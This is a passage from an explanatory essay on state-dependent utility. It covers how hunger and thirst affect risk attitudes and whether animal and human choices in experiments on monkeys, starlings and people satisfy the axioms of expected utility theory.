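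p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(x).

We can therefore replace a person's beliefs with any others and adjust the utilities to compensate without changing any choice, so choices reveal only the product of probability and utility. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls it a convention to assume that utility does not depend on the state.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities this convention produces can depend on the currency. Suppose a euro will buy one dollar if a certain candidate wins an election and two dollars if the candidate loses. A person who cares only about the average number of dollars is indifferent between winning $1 if the candidate wins and $1 if the candidate loses, so the method gives each result a probability of one half. The same person is indifferent between €2 if the candidate wins and €1 if the candidate loses, because either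 prize would be worth $2. If the prizes are measured in euros, the method therefore gives a win a probability of one third.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) considers a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. If money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, because they can enjoy it together, it implies about 82%. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised an example of this kind in a letter to Savage, who replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

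The problem doesn't affect predictions of how much insurance people buy, because every matching pair of beliefs and utilities predicts the same purchases. But it matters to a government that wants to know why people buy little cover. Better information could help people who underestimate the risk, while people to whom money is worth less when ill may already have the cover that suits them.

Economists have proposed several ways to recover a person's beliefs. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the choices the person would make under a given set of probabilities, and require these hypothetical choices to be consistent with the actual ones. Jacques Drèze's approach uses situations where people can influence what happens, because the effort someone makes to avoid illness reveals something about how much better health is for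 them. Dreze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, find that this approach sometimes recovers beliefs only in part. Baccelli disputes the common view that it is the only way to identify beliefs from choices.

Tsakas's own solution uses a second uncertain event that the wife does not care about in itself. Suppose that her husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a trial, and she is not told which. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which one he had. Her bets on whether he had the drug, made conditional on whether he recovers, therefore reveal her real beliefs about it. Suppose she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that he had the drug if he recovers and a 40% chance if he does not. Since his overall chance of having had the drug is 50%, her overall probability of recovery, r, must satisfy (2/3)r + 0.4(1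 − r) = 0.5. So r is 37.5%, and her probability of recovery on the placebo is 25%.

### Why stated odds avoid the problem

In the London experiment, the men saw four equally likely cards, so the researchers did not need to infer the men's beliefs about the probabilities. Each man was equally hungry whichever card came up, so his hunger could change the utility function for the whole lottery but not for one card relative to another. The researchers therefore needed to estimate only one function for the fasting choices and one for the fed choices.

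Even when the odds are stated, we cannot tell from people's choices whether money is worth more to a hungry person than to a fed one. This does not matter in the London experiment, because each lottery paid out in the same bodily state whichever card was drawn. It would matter if people bet on their own bodily state, for example by choosing between one sandwich if they are hungry at noon tomorrow and two sandwiches if they are not.

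People may still distort stated odds. When participants have to learn the odds, as in van Swieten and colleagues' second task, researchers again don't know what participants believe the odds are.

### Hunger as a drive

Health economists who use two utility functions do not think that a patient's underlying preferences have changed. Viscusi and Evans describe health as one component of a stable preference, much as Stigler and Becker kept tastes fixed while a listener's skill at appreciating music grew. The economist George Loewenstein instead separates bodily drives from tastes. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) groups hunger and thirst with sexual desire, moods, pain and drug craving as "visceral factors". Hunger is unpleasant in itself, and it also makes food more desirable compared with other things. In his account, tastes change slowly through experience, whereas hunger comes and goes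 within hours and leaves no lasting change.

A state-dependent utility function can describe much of this. Someone who eats three slices of pie when hungry and one when full may have a single stable function u(c, s), where c is food and s is hunger. Loewenstein's more troubling claim is that drives make people act against what they see as their own interests, and that people underestimate how strongly they will be affected by drives they do not currently feel.

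Read and van Leeuwen, in *Predicting Hunger* (1998), tested whether people's current hunger affects what they choose to eat on a later day. Participants chose between fruit and junk food to receive a week later, either in the late afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or just after lunch, when they could expect to be full. Participants who were hungry when they chose picked more junk food than those who were not.

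When hunger changes what people order for a later date, the standard theory has more trouble explaining it than it does explaining why they eat more when hungry. Eating a chocolate bar when hungry and eating it after lunch can count as different outcomes, but a bar that arrives next Tuesday after lunch is the same outcome whether the person orders it hungry or full. If hunger changes what the person orders, they have ranked the same outcomes differently on two occasions, which contradicts the claim that preferences do not change over time. The London study raised the same difficulty because the men could spend the money only after breakfast, but its evidence of an effect was weaker.

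An economist might reply that someone who is hungry at four o'clock today may take this as evidence that they will be hungry at four o'clock next week, and order accordingly. This is possible, but most adults have already lived through thousands of afternoons, so one more should hardly change what they expect. It also does not explain why hunger this afternoon should affect an order for just after lunch. A better objection is that hunger in this experiment varied with the time of day, so tiredness or mood in the late afternoon may have contributed to the results.

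A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let people choose again, and they took junk food much more often than they had in advance. This may be partly because people misjudge their future hunger, but many also want to eat healthily next week and make an exception today.

### Projection bias

Loewenstein and two other economists later turned the idea into a formula. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, propose that people exaggerate how far their future tastes will resemble their present ones. A person who is now in state s predicts that the utility of consuming c in a future state s′ will be

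ũ(c, s′ | s) = (1 − α)u(c, s′) + αu(c, s),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 0 the prediction is correct, and when α is 1 the person assumes that their tastes will not change at all. In between, as Bushong (2025) puts it in the lecture slides *Projection Bias*, people understand the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change.

Suppose that a chocolate bar has a utility of 10 to a hungry person and 4 to a satisfied one, and that an apple has a utility of 7 to a hungry person and 6 to a satisfied one. The snack will arrive after lunch, when the person will be satisfied and the apple will be better. Someone who is already satisfied when ordering chooses the apple, whatever the value of α. For a hungry person with α = 0.5, the predicted utility of the bar is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, and that of the apple is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5, so they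 order the bar and will regret it. A hungry person orders the bar whenever α is more than 0.4.

That threshold depends on how we scale utility in the two states. If we double the hungry utilities to 20 and 14, a hungry person's choices about food to eat now stay the same, but any α above 0.25 changes the order for next week. Snack choices alone therefore cannot show how strong the bias is. A researcher also needs a way to compare utility when hungry with utility when full, such as how much people would pay for each snack in each state.

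The formula requires little change to expected utility theory, because at any one moment ũ is a weighted average of two utility functions and is therefore itself a utility function. A hungry person who uses ũ to compare lotteries over next week's snacks, and weights the outcomes by their correct probabilities, satisfies all four axioms, including independence. After lunch the same person still satisfies them, with a different ũ. Only the claim that preferences stay the same over time fails, because the person forecasts future utility wrongly, even though u(c, s) itself never changes.

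Projection bias could also explain a change in gambling for money that people will spend after they have eaten. A fasting man might value the prizes partly as though he would still be fasting when he spent them. This would change his attitude to risk only if hunger at the time of spending changed the curvature of his utility for money, and the model does not determine whether it does, or in which direction.

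## How a brain could carry hunger into the value of a gamble

Unlike projection bias, a theory from neuroscience predicts whether an animal should become more or less cautious as its hunger or thirst grows. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) derive this prediction from a definition of reward as the relief of a bodily need.

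### Reward as the relief of a need

The body keeps its water, glucose and temperature close to ideal levels, which physiologists call setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin use the word "drive" for an animal's distance from its setpoints. If the animal is d₁ units from one setpoint, d₂ from another and so on, its drive is

D = (d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants and n > m > 1. The reward from a drink is the amount by which it lowers the drive.

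Suppose the animal has only one need, n is 3 and m is 2, so its drive is d^1.5. If it is 100 units short of water, a drink of 10 units lowers its drive from 1,000 to 853.8, a reward of 146.2. If it is only 10 units short, the same drink gives a reward of 31.6. The drink is therefore worth more to the thirstier animal, as we would expect.

The shape of the curve also changes. For the thirstier animal, the first five units of the drink are worth 74.1 and the next five 72.1, so its utility is almost a straight line. For the other animal, the first five units are worth 20.4 and the next five only 11.2. The thirstier animal should therefore be less risk averse. If the gamble is an even chance of 0 or 10 units, the certainty equivalent c satisfies

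(d − c)^1.5 = ½d^1.5 + ½(d − 10)^1.5,

which gives 4.93 units at a deficit of 100 and 3.70 at a deficit of 10.

This model is a case of expected utility theory. The animal's drive before it chooses is the same whichever option it takes, so maximising expected reward means minimising the expected drive that remains. The negative of the drive is then a utility function of total holdings, and this function is the same however thirsty the animal is.

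The logarithmic function of body water is also fixed, but it makes a thirsty animal more cautious. We can compare the two functions in an animal with a setpoint of 110 units, which holds 10 units at a deficit of 100 and 100 units at a deficit of 10.

| Utility function | Certainty equivalent when very thirsty (holds 10) | Certainty equivalent when slightly thirsty (holds 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of water held | 4.14 | 4.88 |
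| Negative of the drive | 4.93 | 3.70 |

With one need, any n and m that Keramati and Gutkin allow, not just 3 and 2, make the animal less risk averse as its deficit grows. They did not test this prediction. In their simulation of risk, the animal's energy stayed close to its setpoint, and it learned to prefer a place with steady food to one with variable food.

Both functions are fixed, so experiments can distinguish between them, but the results differ between species. Yamada and colleagues' monkeys and Leblond and colleagues' mice became more cautious when thirsty, which fits the logarithm but not the drive model. The New York participants became less cautious about water when thirsty, which fits the drive model but not the logarithm. The juncos' choices contradict both functions, because the birds preferred the gamble when short of energy and neither function ever makes an animal risk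 seeking.

A second need complicates the prediction. If the animal that is 10 units short of water is also 100 units short of food, its certainty equivalent for the same water gamble falls from 3.70 to 2.06. In this model, thirst makes an animal less cautious about water, but hunger makes it more cautious. If an animal eats less when it is thirsty, withholding water may increase both deficits. The animal still becomes less cautious if both deficits grow together, since its certainty equivalent rises from 2.30 when both are 10 to 4.83 when both are 100.

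### Small sips and multipliers

The drive model has the same difficulty with sips as the logarithm. Under the model, a monkey 100 ml short of water should value an even chance of 0 or 0.3 ml at 0.1499 ml, and one 10 ml short should value it at 0.1494 ml, a difference too small for any experiment to measure.

Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal judges a drink by its taste, before the water reaches the blood. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same water delivered straight to the stomach. Taste could therefore make a sip seem larger than it is. If 0.3 ml tasted like 10 ml, the monkey with the small deficit would value the gamble at 0.11 ml, which is noticeably cautious. But if taste exaggerated every drink by the same factor, 1 ml would seem like 33 ml, far past the setpoint, and the monkey should refuse it. The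 thirstier monkey would also still be less cautious, contrary to what Yamada and colleagues found.

When rewards are small, the drive model reduces to a simpler one, in which the value of a drink is its size multiplied by a number that depends on thirst. Minamimoto, Yamada and colleagues (2012), in *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation*, tested a model of this kind. Two macaques worked for one, two, four or eight drops of water while the researchers took a blood sample every 15 minutes. As the monkeys drank, their blood became less concentrated and they made more errors on trials that offered one drop. The researchers multiplied the number of drops by

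(O − ρ)/(O_max − ρ),

where O is the blood's osmolality, O_max is its highest value in the session and ρ is the level at which the monkey would no longer want water.

A multiplier like this cannot change the monkey's attitude to risk, because multiplying every utility by the same number does not change how the monkey ranks water gambles. It can only make the monkey work less hard for water or give it up for food more readily. Satiety must change the shape of the utility curve, not just its height, to explain why Fujimoto and Minamimoto's monkeys took more risk as they drank.

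Hunger seems to raise the brain's response to food in particular. Dopamine neurons respond to cues that predict a reward. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025) reports that stimulating a group of neurons that promote hunger amplified the dopamine neurons' responses to cues for food but not to cues for water. If the amplification multiplied the response to every amount of food by the same number, it would make food more attractive without changing how an animal gambles for it. The animals saw cues for food and water but no gambles, so the experiment does not show whether the amplification works this way.

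### Utility curves that follow recent rewards

Utility curves can change shape even when experimenters don't try to change an animal's hunger or thirst. In *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021) measured the curves of three macaques using repeated certainty equivalents, as in their laboratory's juice study described earlier. This time they kept the range of rewards constant for weeks before changing it. Monkey A, for example, received rewards of 0 to 0.5 ml for 22 days, 0 to 1 ml for 31 days, and 0.5 to 1 ml for 17 days.

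The monkeys' curves were mostly S-shaped, convex for small amounts and concave for large ones, with a turning point between risk seeking and risk aversion. Suppose the turning point is at 0.3 ml when the range is 0 to 0.5 ml. When the range doubles, the turning point stays at 0.3 ml if the curve is fixed and moves to 0.6 ml if the curve stretches to fit the new range. A monkey choosing between a certain 0.4 ml and an even chance of 0.3 or 0.5 ml would then take the certain drink if its curve is fixed and gamble if its curve has stretched.

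Bujold and colleagues expressed the result as a coefficient that is 0 if the curve for a narrow range is a segment of the curve for the wide range, and 1 if it is a rescaled copy of the whole wide-range curve.

| Monkey | Narrow range | Adaptation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 ml | 0.51 |
| A | 0.5 to 1 ml | 0.21 |
| B | 0 to 0.5 ml | 1.14 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 ml | 0.69 |
| C | 0 to 0.5 ml | 0.98 |

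Most of the curves had only partly adapted, and the turning points for monkeys A and B were still shifted towards the rewards those monkeys had received before. Monkey C's curve had adapted almost completely when the researchers measured it again after 54 weeks on the low range. The coefficients are not a product of the method, because simulating monkey B with a curve that never adapts gave coefficients of 0.01 and 0.10.

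One reason for a brain to adapt in this way is that a neuron's firing rate is limited. If the rate can vary between 0 and 50 impulses a second and the rewards lie between 0 and 0.5 ml, the rate can rise by 10 impulses a second for each extra 0.1 ml. If the rewards go up to 1 ml, it can rise by only 5. Fitting the range of firing rates to the current rewards therefore makes small differences between them easier to detect. Bujold and colleagues cite 2019 recordings by Conen and Padoa-Schioppa in which neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that is important for valuing rewards, adjusted partly to the rewards in each block of choices.

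Thirst might account for some of the shift. The average trial gave about 0.25 ml in the low range and 0.75 ml in the high range, so the monkeys drank much more in the high range unless they worked far fewer trials there. Their turning points also moved up with the range, which made them more willing to gamble over a given amount, as Fujimoto and Minamimoto's monkeys were when they had drunk more. The researchers who varied the range did not measure thirst, so we cannot tell how much of the shift came from hydration rather than from the rewards the monkeys had got used to.

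Bujold and colleagues contrast their result with the "stable and fixed preferences assumed by normative economic models". The contrast is fair for a model with one fixed utility function of the amount gained. It is also fair for a model in which preferences do not change over time, unless we count what a monkey drank in earlier weeks as part of the outcome.

The change in the curves with the range is not evidence against the axioms, because none of them links choices made in different months. The researchers relied on expected utility theory to produce the curves, since they fitted each day's choices with a formula that multiplies utility by the true probability. The curves stayed roughly the same as long as the range did, as a test within one condition requires. In two monkeys, they also predicted choices between other gambles fairly well, except for monkey B on the full range. However,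 all these gambles had even odds, so the study could not have detected most ways monkeys might distort probabilities.

### Satiety in the orbitofrontal cortex

Satiety can selectively reduce a neuron's response to one kind of reward. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, a review, describes a neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex of a macaque that responded to the taste of glucose. As the monkey drank its fill of glucose, the neuron's response to glucose fell to zero, but its response to blackcurrant juice hardly changed.

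Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, connected this effect with choice. Two monkeys chose between pairs of bundles, each of which could contain both blackcurrant juice and another drink, such as grape juice or water. With bundles, the researchers could measure the value of a drink that a monkey no longer liked much by adding more of the other drink until the monkey was indifferent between the bundles again.

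At the start of one session, a monkey was indifferent between 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice and a bundle of 0.1 ml of blackcurrant and 0.3 ml of grape. The 0.3 ml of grape was therefore worth 0.5 ml of blackcurrant. As the monkey drank, the bundle needed more and more blackcurrant to match the 0.6 ml, so the grape juice was losing value relative to blackcurrant. This method measures only relative value, so if both juices had lost the same share of their value, the monkey would have remained indifferent between the same bundles.

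The researchers found 98 orbitofrontal neurons whose activity followed the value of the bundle the monkey chose, and the activity of 82 changed with satiety. In one neuron, the peak response to the bundle with the most grape juice fell by 75%, from 15.2 to 3.8 impulses a second. For the bundle with the most blackcurrant juice, the peak fell by 29%, from 15.5 to 11. Tiredness or boredom is unlikely to explain the result, since it should have affected both juices alike. But many neurons did not change in the direction expected from the choices. When one of the two bundles was empty, 31 of the 55 neurons that fired more for higher value became less active with satiety, while 21 became more active. The researchers found these increases hard to reconcile with a signal of value.

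As a monkey drank, some of the curves connecting bundles that it found equally good also changed from convex to concave. Satiety therefore did more than multiply the value of grape juice by a smaller number. If the values of the two juices add up, a multiplier can make such a curve flatter or steeper, but it cannot change it from convex to concave.

So a bodily state can change the shape of value as well as its size. But the experiment did not include gambles, so we cannot tell from it whether the change makes an animal more or less cautious.

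The monkeys' choices remained orderly when they were sated. The researchers could still fit smooth curves through equally preferred bundles, and the monkeys still preferred bundles with more of either juice. In earlier tests, the same laboratory had found that monkeys' choices between bundles were complete and transitive, and that adding a third option did not reverse the preference between the first two. This last property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.

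### Brain scans of hungry gamblers

Geysen and colleagues also scanned men's brains in their fasting experiment. For 26 of the 37 men, they could compare brain activity during gambles for money when the men were hungry and when they were not. They used each man's choices to calculate how much each gamble was worth to him, then looked for brain areas where activity rose with this value.

They found such areas where earlier studies had, including the ventral striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons, and the posterior cingulate cortex. But hunger did not detectably change the relation between activity and value, or the difference in activity between risky and safe choices, in any area they tested. Changes in the hormone ghrelin did not predict differences in brain activity either.

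This agrees with the men's behaviour, which hunger did not clearly change, but it is weak evidence that hunger leaves the brain's valuation of money alone. Geysen and colleagues acknowledge that the scans may have missed subtle effects. A scan also averages activity over a great many neurons, so opposite responses could cancel out. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found such responses in neighbouring neurons, some of which fire more for higher value while others fire less.

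We know more about the brain circuit that makes hungry animals accept danger. Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026), in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, put fruit flies' food behind an electric shock barrier. Starved flies tolerated the shock, but only when they could smell food. Neurons that respond to hunger act on a second group that also receives signals about the smell of food, and this second group suppresses the neurons that respond to the shock. An economist could say that the utility of a shock changes with the fly's bodily state. But as with the mock predator, boldness towards a danger does not show that starved flies would prefer the riskier of two options with the same average payoff.

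### Computing value afresh does not break the axioms

These experiments suggest that the brain recalculates the value of a reward when an animal's needs or recent rewards change. An animal without fixed utilities could still be maximising expected utility, because how its brain arrives at values is a separate question from whether its choices are consistent.

Suppose that an animal stores no utilities at all. Before each choice it senses its deficit, works out the drive that each outcome would leave, and averages these using the correct probabilities. A gamble's value then changes whenever the animal drinks. At any given deficit, however, its choices satisfy all four axioms. It gives each option a single number, so its preferences are complete and transitive, and the numbers change smoothly with the probabilities, so they are continuous. Independence follows because the value of a mixture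 is the average of the values of its parts:

EU(qL + (1 − q)N) = q × EU(L) + (1 − q) × EU(N).

Therefore, if L is better than M, a mixture of L and N is better than the same mixture of M and N. This is true whether the brain looked the numbers up or worked them out a moment ago.

A brain with fixed values can also violate the axioms. Suppose that a monkey always values juice in proportion to its amount, but treats a 50% chance as though it were 44% and a 25% chance as though it were 30%. It prefers a certain 0.2 ml to a 50% chance of 0.4 ml, which it values at 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.176. If we halve both probabilities, it values a 50% chance of 0.2 ml at 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.088 and a 25% chance of 0.4 ml at 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12. It now prefers the second option, which violates independence even though the value of juice has not changed.

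Recalculation does violate expected utility theory when the value of an option depends on what the animal is comparing it with. Suppose B is always worth 4 and C always 3.5, but A is worth 5 next to B and 3 next to C. The animal then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which breaks transitivity even though its hunger hasn't changed. The dopamine model that van Swieten and colleagues fitted to hungry volunteers can in principle produce such a cycle, because the weight it gives to the spread of a symbol's rewards depends on the symbol shown with it.

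According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, a model of the orbitofrontal cortex published in 2026, neurons there respond to an option in the same way whatever the alternatives are, which supports transitive choice. These neurons could still adapt more slowly, over weeks to larger rewards or over an hour to a full stomach.

Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, tested expected utility theory's continuity axiom on neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe that helps assign value to what an animal sees. They recorded from 156 neurons while two macaques saw a cue for the probability of a reward and then a cue for its size. Twenty-seven neurons responded to probability, 39 to size and 10 to both.

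The continuity axiom implies that if a monkey prefers 0.6 ml to 0.4 ml, and 0.4 ml to 0.05 ml, there is some probability of getting 0.6 ml rather than 0.05 ml at which it is indifferent between that gamble and a certain 0.4 ml. For a risk-neutral monkey, that probability is about 64%. These monkeys generally accepted a lower probability because they liked risk. The researchers found that neurons responded equally to the gamble and the certain drink at about the probability where the monkey was indifferent, not where the two options had the same average volume. Neurons can therefore carry a value that is specific to one animal and still be consistent with the axiom.

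Prospect theory also satisfies continuity, so continuity is not the most demanding of the axioms. A model with distorted probabilities fitted monkey A's choices clearly better than expected utility theory did, but the two models fitted monkey B's choices about equally well. Monkey A may therefore have violated independence, in an experiment that did not vary its thirst.

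## Starlings and monkeys tested for consistent choice

Testing the axioms requires preferences that stay the same from one choice to the next, which is hard to arrange with animals. An experimenter can tell a person what each option provides, but an animal has to learn it by eating or drinking, which changes its bodily state. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) showed that differences in food intake can easily make starlings' choices look inconsistent.

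### A poor option that changes starlings' choices

Economists expect a consistent chooser to ignore inferior options added to a menu. Under one version of this requirement, regularity, adding an option can't increase any existing option's share of choices. The stricter constant-ratio rule requires the relative shares of the existing options to stay the same. People often break both rules, and sellers exploit this by placing a poor product, or decoy, beside the one they want to sell. Biologists reported similar effects in hummingbirds, honeybees and jays, and took them as evidence of irrational choice.

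The starlings pecked coloured keys for food. In each phase of the experiment, they could learn about a large meal, a quick meal and one of two decoys. A 60-second pause followed every meal.

| Option | Food units | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick meal | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
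| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Food per second of delay predicts starlings' preferences well, and by that measure the two decoys are equally poor. But a bird that trains with the slow decoy eats much more than one that trains with the small decoy. The two explanations of decoy effects therefore make opposite predictions. If birds judge options by comparison, the slow decoy should make them favour the large meal, which is the same size as the decoy but arrives sooner. If food intake matters, preferences should depend on how much the birds have eaten, whether or not a decoy is on offer.

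Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested the effect of intake alone by giving ten birds no decoys, only free food in the amounts that one decoy or the other would have supplied. The birds preferred the large meal more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.008). Six other birds, trained with the decoys, also tended to prefer the large meal more in the phase with the small decoy (p = 0.06). The difference between phases widened over a session (p = 0.006), as expected if it came from accumulating food. When the researchers gave another six birds enough extra food to equalise intake between the phases, the difference disappeared (p = 0.68).

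The uncompensated birds also appeared to violate regularity. They chose the quick meal more often from three options, including the slow decoy, than from two options in the other phase (p = 0.049). When the researchers compared menus of two and three within the same phase, where intake was equal, they found no violation.

The groups were small, and a p-value of 0.68 with six birds doesn't show that decoys have no effect of their own. Schuck-Paim and colleagues also don't report a direct comparison of the compensated and uncompensated birds. The best evidence comes from the ten birds that never saw a decoy, whose choices show that a difference in food intake is enough to change how often starlings choose one option over another.

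The researchers attribute the change to how much a bird loses by choosing the worse option. If the value of reserves is their square root, gaining five units instead of two is worth an extra 0.28 to a bird with 25 units but only 0.15 to a bird with 100. A well-fed bird loses less, so it may pick the worse option more often. The starlings were also slower to peck when they had eaten more, which suggests that they cared less. The same explanation fits Yamada's marmosets, which chose more erratically when sated.

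Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspect that food intake explains some earlier reports of irrationality. Grey jays offered a choice between one raisin and three collected about 62 raisins, while jays offered only single raisins collected about 25. The second group later went deeper into a tube, where a bird may feel less safe, to get three raisins. The original researchers attributed this to a bias in how the jays compared options, but the jays with smaller hoards may have needed food more. When hummingbirds were also offered a poorer type of flower, they chose it about a fifth of the time. If they split their other choices evenly, their energy intake fell by about 6%. Schuck-Paim and colleagues did not test either explanation, and they do not claim that bodily state accounts for every inconsistency in animals.

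A person can prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later without violating transitivity, because they make each choice in a different state. Experimenters therefore have to hold the state constant when they test the axioms.

They may also need to control the conditions in which the animal learned about the options, because equal hunger on the day of the test does not remove the effects of those conditions. Yamada describes experiments in which grasshoppers preferred foods they had eaten when short of energy, whatever their energy state when choosing. In the 2013 study *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven starlings chose between two options with the same delay to food. In 69.7% of choices, they took the option that had ranked higher in the context where they learned about it.

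### A pair of choices that no utility function allows

A real violation can be small and easy to state. Suppose someone prefers 3 for certain to an 80% chance of 4, and also prefers a 20% chance of 4 to a 25% chance of 3. Kahneman and Tversky made a version of this example famous, and many people do choose this way. If we set u(0) = 0, the preference for the certain 3 means that

u(3) > 0.8u(4).

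The preference for the 20% chance of 4 means that

0.2u(4) > 0.25u(3).

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8u(4) > u(3), which contradicts the other inequality. So no utility function, whatever its shape, allows both choices. Economists call this a common-ratio test, because dividing both chances of winning in one pair by the same number, here four, gives the chances in the other.

The contradiction disappears if the person makes one choice hungry and the other sated. Suppose the utility function is √x when hungry and x when sated. The hungry person prefers a certain 3 to an 80% chance of 4, because √3 ≈ 1.73 is more than 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The sated person prefers a 20% chance of 4 to a 25% chance of 3, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 is more than 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

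An experimenter can test this excuse. Under the same hungry function, a person who is still hungry when asked about the smaller chances will take the 25% chance of 3, because its expected utility is 0.43, against 0.40 for the alternative. Under the sated function, a sated person will refuse the certain 3 and take the 80% chance of 4. If the person makes the original pair of choices while hungry throughout or sated throughout, the excuse fails.

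The change in utility must also be large enough to reverse the choice. With a power utility function xᵃ, the person takes the certain 3 if a is below about 0.78 and gambles if it is above. The fitted exponents for the London and New York participants were all between 0.45 and 0.65, whether they were hungry or fed and whether the outcomes were money, food or water. A hunger-induced shift of the size measured in those experiments could not produce this reversal.

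### Three monkeys and 108 tests of independence

In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) were the first to test the independence axiom in monkeys. Three macaques chose between gambles over 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml of juice or water. On the screen, the height of a bar showed an amount and its length the probability. The monkeys had made more than 10,000 practice choices, so poor learning probably does not explain their errors.

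Each monkey faced 18 common-ratio tests and 18 common-consequence tests. A common-consequence test changes a part that both options share. For example, one option might be a certain 0.25 ml, and the other a 30% chance of 0.5 ml, a 50% chance of 0.25 ml and a 20% chance of nothing. Both include a 50% chance of 0.25 ml, which the test replaces with nothing. The monkey then chooses between a 50% chance of 0.25 ml and a 30% chance of 0.5 ml. Since both options change in the same way, the independence axiom requires the monkey's preference to stay the same.

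The monkeys' preferences reversed outright in 9 of the 108 tests, or 8%. Eight of the nine reversals came from monkey A. Smaller but statistically significant changes in how often a monkey chose the safer option appeared in 50 tests, or 46%.

Not all of those 50 count against the axiom, because the monkeys' choices were partly random. The researchers assumed that an animal picks the better option more reliably the larger its advantage in expected utility, D, which is the same rule that could explain the mice's indifference. In a common-ratio test, cutting all the winning chances to a quarter also cuts D to a quarter. A monkey that chose the safer option 80% of the time would then choose it only 59% of the time, without violating independence. Because it would still choose the safer option more than half the time, an outright reversal is stronger evidence. In a common-consequence test, D doesn't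 change, so under this model any systematic change is a violation. The clearest evidence is therefore the 22 significant changes in the 54 common-consequence tests, where chance alone would produce about three.

Some of these changes were large. In the common-consequence tests, each monkey's largest change raised its choice of the safer option, by 51, 33 and 25 percentage points. The usual pattern is that of the person in the example, who plays safe when one option is certain and gambles when both are risky. In 41 of the 50 significant changes, the monkeys instead became more cautious in the altered pair.

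### How much does probability weighting explain?

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues attribute the violations to the monkeys' distorted weighting of probabilities. They fitted three models to each monkey's choices: one that maximises the average amount of juice, expected utility theory, and prospect theory, which adds probability weights. They compared the models using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better.

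| Model | Monkey A | Monkey B | Monkey C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount | 204.4 | 144.8 | 216.8 |
| Expected utility | 149.5 | 118.7 | 115.6 |
| Prospect theory | 140.5 | 114.4 | 110.4 |

Prospect theory fitted best for all three animals, but most of its improvement over a model based on the average amount comes from allowing a curved utility function. Adding probability weights improves the fit much less.

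Monkey A's fitted weights show how distortion can produce the unusual direction. Its utility was almost a straight line, but it treated an 80% chance as about 97%. Such an animal would choose an 80% chance of 0.4 ml over a certain 0.3 ml, because 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.39. Dividing both chances by eight leaves a choice between a 10% chance of 0.4 ml and a 12.5% chance of 0.3 ml. The fitted weights for these chances are about 14% and 19%, which makes the options worth 0.055 and 0.058. The animal would now choose the smaller, likelier drink.

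The explanation is only partial. In the common-consequence tests, the changes predicted from the fitted weights for each session correlated with the measured changes at 0.46, 0.21 and 0.29 in the three monkeys. The monkeys faced each test only about 6 to 18 times per session, so some of the mismatch is sampling noise. Other randomness may also contribute. For example, a gamble with three possible drinks may be harder to read than one with two, but the researchers' model assumes that the monkeys are equally reliable with both.

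The experiment neither measured nor varied thirst. The computer presented the pairs of gambles in random order, so the monkeys were on average equally thirsty for each half of a test. This protects the common-consequence tests from changes in thirst, because D is the same for the original and the altered pair at any level of thirst.

It doesn't fully protect the common-ratio tests. Suppose a monkey picks the certain drink 99% of the time in one state, which lasts for 30% of the session, and 25% of the time in its other state. Over the whole session, it picks the certain drink 47% of the time. If both options' chances of winning are divided by four, the same utilities and the same reliability give 76% and 43% in the two states, and 53% over the session. The pooled preference reverses although the monkey obeys independence in both states. An experimenter who records thirst and analyses the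 states separately can avoid mistaking this reversal for a violation of independence.

*Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) compares two monkeys choosing between gambles for water with 126 people choosing between the same kinds of gambles for up to $20. Both monkeys violated the independence axiom in both directions. Some of the people violated it too, but their average choices showed no significant violation. A statistical model fitted to the people's violations failed to predict the monkeys' violations (correlation 0.08), although a model of the people's ordinary choices predicted the monkeys' ordinary choices well (0.81 and 0.83). Seak and colleagues say that variable choices may explain part of the monkeys' violations.

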